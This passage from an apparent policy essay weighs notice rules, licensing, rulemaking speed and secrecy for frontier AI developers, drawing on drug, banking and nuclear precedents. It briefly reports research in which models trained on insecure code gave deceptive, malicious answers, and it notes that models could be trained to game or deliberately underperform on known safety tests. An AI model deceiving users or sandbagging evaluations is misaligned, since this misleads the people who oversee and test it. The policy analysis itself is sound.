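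Even for drug companies, the incentive fades quickly once a drug is approved. The FDA often requires further studies after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on the drugs that the agency approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 studies they had promised. Some studies may have needed more time, but the companies already had their approvals, so the agency was much less able to hurry them.

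Defenders of a notice rule can reply that few developers will go long without selling a model. Training the largest models is extremely expensive, investors expect revenue, and a company that keeps its best model in-house usually still sells others. Legislators could therefore enforce the notice rule when a model is released. The law could require the developer to state when its staff first used the model and when it notified the government, and could delay the release if the notice was missing. An investigational new drug application (IND) must likewise disclose earlier human trials of the drug.

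The threat of a delayed sale would work on a company that sells its models after six weeks, but it would work badly on one that waits two years. Delaney and colleagues noted that a company whose model speeds up its own research has a reason to wait. The threat is therefore weakest against the developers whose internal use matters most.

Banking takes another approach, in which companies need permission to exist as well as permission for particular products. Carpenter and Ezell report that American bank regulators see hundreds of indicators from each institution every quarter, and that government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022. Nothing similar exists for AI developers. The paper attributes part of the difference to regulation itself, which makes companies set up compliance departments that produce records and answer officials' questions. A lack of regulation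 may therefore be part of the reason an industry looks too opaque to regulate.

New York and Illinois have taken a small step in this direction by barring large developers from operating in the state without a current disclosure statement, so even those that use their models only internally will have to meet a government requirement. The rule would be stronger if it applied nationally and officials could suspend a company's registration for hiding its work, as the CDC can suspend a laboratory's.

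### Thirty days in a fast-moving field

AI abilities improve quickly, perhaps too quickly for any official timetable to keep up. One common measure is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete. METR, one of the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face case, publishes the best-known series of these measurements. The newest estimates suggest that this task length doubles about every four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months.

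If length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/4) over *t* months. In 30 days, about a quarter of the doubling time, it grows by about 19 percent (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19). The table applies the formula to several official timetables.

| Timetable | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report in New York or Illinois | 72 hours | 2 percent |
| FDA review of a first drug trial | 30 days | 19 percent |
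| California's summaries of internal-use risk | 3 months | 68 percent |
| Federal clearance for a new set of questions to companies | 268 days | 4.6-fold |
| Select agent list review, as Congress requires | 2 years | 64-fold |

These figures depend heavily on the rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, at which time horizons would grow 26 percent in thirty days and nearly 300-fold in two years. The trend could also slow, and METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons beyond about 16 hours. Danger also does not grow in proportion to task length, so a model that can work alone for 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous.

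A thirty-day wait is tolerable because the model does not improve while officials review it, unless its developer keeps training it. The wait sets the company back about a month relative to rivals that do not have to wait. If every American developer faced the same rule, only foreign competitors would gain. A month would still be a serious delay for a company that plans to announce a model six weeks after first using it, and the company would press officials to answer sooner, as drug sponsors do.

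Lists and detailed rules are a much bigger problem because they go out of date. The latest review of the select agent list took almost five years. A list of dangerous AI abilities revised that slowly would describe models that nobody had used for years. Anderson-Samways and Acharya note that the World Health Organization has made the same complaint about lists of germs, because new techniques create risks that the lists do not yet include.

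Changing a rule can take an American agency between seven months and a year, according to Mark and Scher, not counting the time needed to write the rule or answer the comments. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a significant proposal. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 for a complex rule, and the office can take another 90 days to review the final version.

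An agency that wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions also needs clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher estimate that this takes up to 208 days, but their total leaves out the final step they list, a 60-day review, which brings it to 268. Parts of the two processes can overlap. Each substantial change to the questions could require a new clearance, so they urge Congress to exempt AI rules from these procedures.

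Agencies can already move faster by skipping public comment when they have "good cause". Mark and Scher cite a 2012 government survey that found agencies had issued about a third of federal rules without prior notice. One court accepted this approach for a 2003 rule on pilots' licences, which aviation agencies issued to keep out security risks. Another court blocked the CDC's mask requirement for travellers, partly because the agency had skipped the comment period without a good enough reason. The CDC had more success in 2021, when it listed the coronavirus hybrids without waiting for comments.

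Issuing rules quickly leaves less time for comments, which can reveal gaps that officials have missed, as the Future of Life Institute's comment on the Commerce Department's proposed AI rule did.

A notification rule is better protected against fast change if its trigger does not refer to the state of the art. The FDA's thirty-day notice has lasted for decades, despite enormous changes in medicine, because its trigger is giving a drug to a person. Giving an unreleased model access to outside systems is a similar trigger, and it would mean the same in 2030 as in 2026. A rule based on a particular amount of computing or a score on a particular test would need regular revision.

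Carpenter and Ezell note that American drug regulation began in 1906 with a power to remove bad products after sale, and gained its main controls over new drugs only in the 1930s and 1962. They suggest that light duties such as registration and reporting could teach officials what stricter rules should contain, and they describe their doubts about approval as a reason to experiment, not as an "impossibility result". They also acknowledge a flaw in this plan, since the worst accidents might leave no chance to learn from them. Anderson-Samways and Acharya fear that rules on AI research may also have to wait for a disaster, because Congress acted on dangerous germs only after Harris's plague order and the anthrax letters.

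### When the dangerous thing is an idea

Governments could try to control AI research by classifying it, as the Atomic Energy Act does with nuclear data that are "born secret". Mark and Scher consider classification sound policy in principle and conclude that it would meet the First Amendment's toughest test.

In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government could block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country. One judge thought the article in *The Progressive* met that standard, but his ruling binds no other court. Officials in that case could point to the known effects of hydrogen bombs. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had been no comparable demonstration of AI's destructive power. The break-ins of 2026 do little to change that, because the damage was modest and nobody is known to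 have died.

It also matters whether code counts as speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence before he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal appeals court sided with him in 1999 because programmers use source code, the form of a program that people read and write, to exchange ideas. It did not extend the ruling to object code, the version that machines execute. The decision is not binding, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

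Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but probably not model weights, because nobody communicates with a colleague by sending trillions of numbers. Their reading is reasonable, but researchers do publish weights so that others can study them, and a court might consider this a form of academic exchange.

If this view is right, the government would have the most freedom to regulate finished models and the least to regulate the research that produces them. On the same view, courts would probably accept a licence requirement for releasing models, provided that the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, developers can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. Some rules would face stricter review because they target particular content, such as instructions for biological weapons,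 but the government might still win. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack.

Mark and Scher suggest that nuclear secrecy may have helped indirectly, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and no private group has been widely reported to have one. This is weak evidence for secrecy in AI. Either the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium or deterrence between states could explain much of the record, and neither would apply to a research paper. As in the nuclear cases, a born-secret rule for AI would also give officials no warning of private work unless Congress added a duty to report it.

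Secrecy would also reduce the number of people who could notice a problem. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that some language models they had trained to write insecure code also gave malicious and deceptive answers in conversations unrelated to code. Because they published the result, developers everywhere could check their own models for the same fault. Under a born-secret rule, the researchers might have needed permission to tell anyone, and officials would have had to recognise the importance of a finding that surprised specialists.

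Openness can also be dangerous. The National Research Council committee warned that a method for predicting which genetic sequences are dangerous would also help people design them. Anderson-Samways and Acharya apply this to AI tests. If a developer knows the questions, it can train a model to pass without making it safer, and a malicious group could train a model to do as badly as possible on them. Anderson-Samways and Acharya would therefore keep tests for the most dangerous abilities out of public view. This supports keeping particular tests and results secret, such as a working recipe for a toxin, but not classifying a whole field. Mark and Scher think courts would be more likely to accept this narrower kind of secrecy.

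A notice rule avoids most of this trouble because it stops nobody from publishing. A developer could send officials a description of a model and post a paper about it the next day. But the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. In September 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably exceeded that limit by requiring social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A developer might cite that ruling against a duty to give its opinion of a model's dangers. It would have a weaker case against a requirement to file facts confidentially, such as how much computing a run will use, which systems a model can reach and who is monitoring it.
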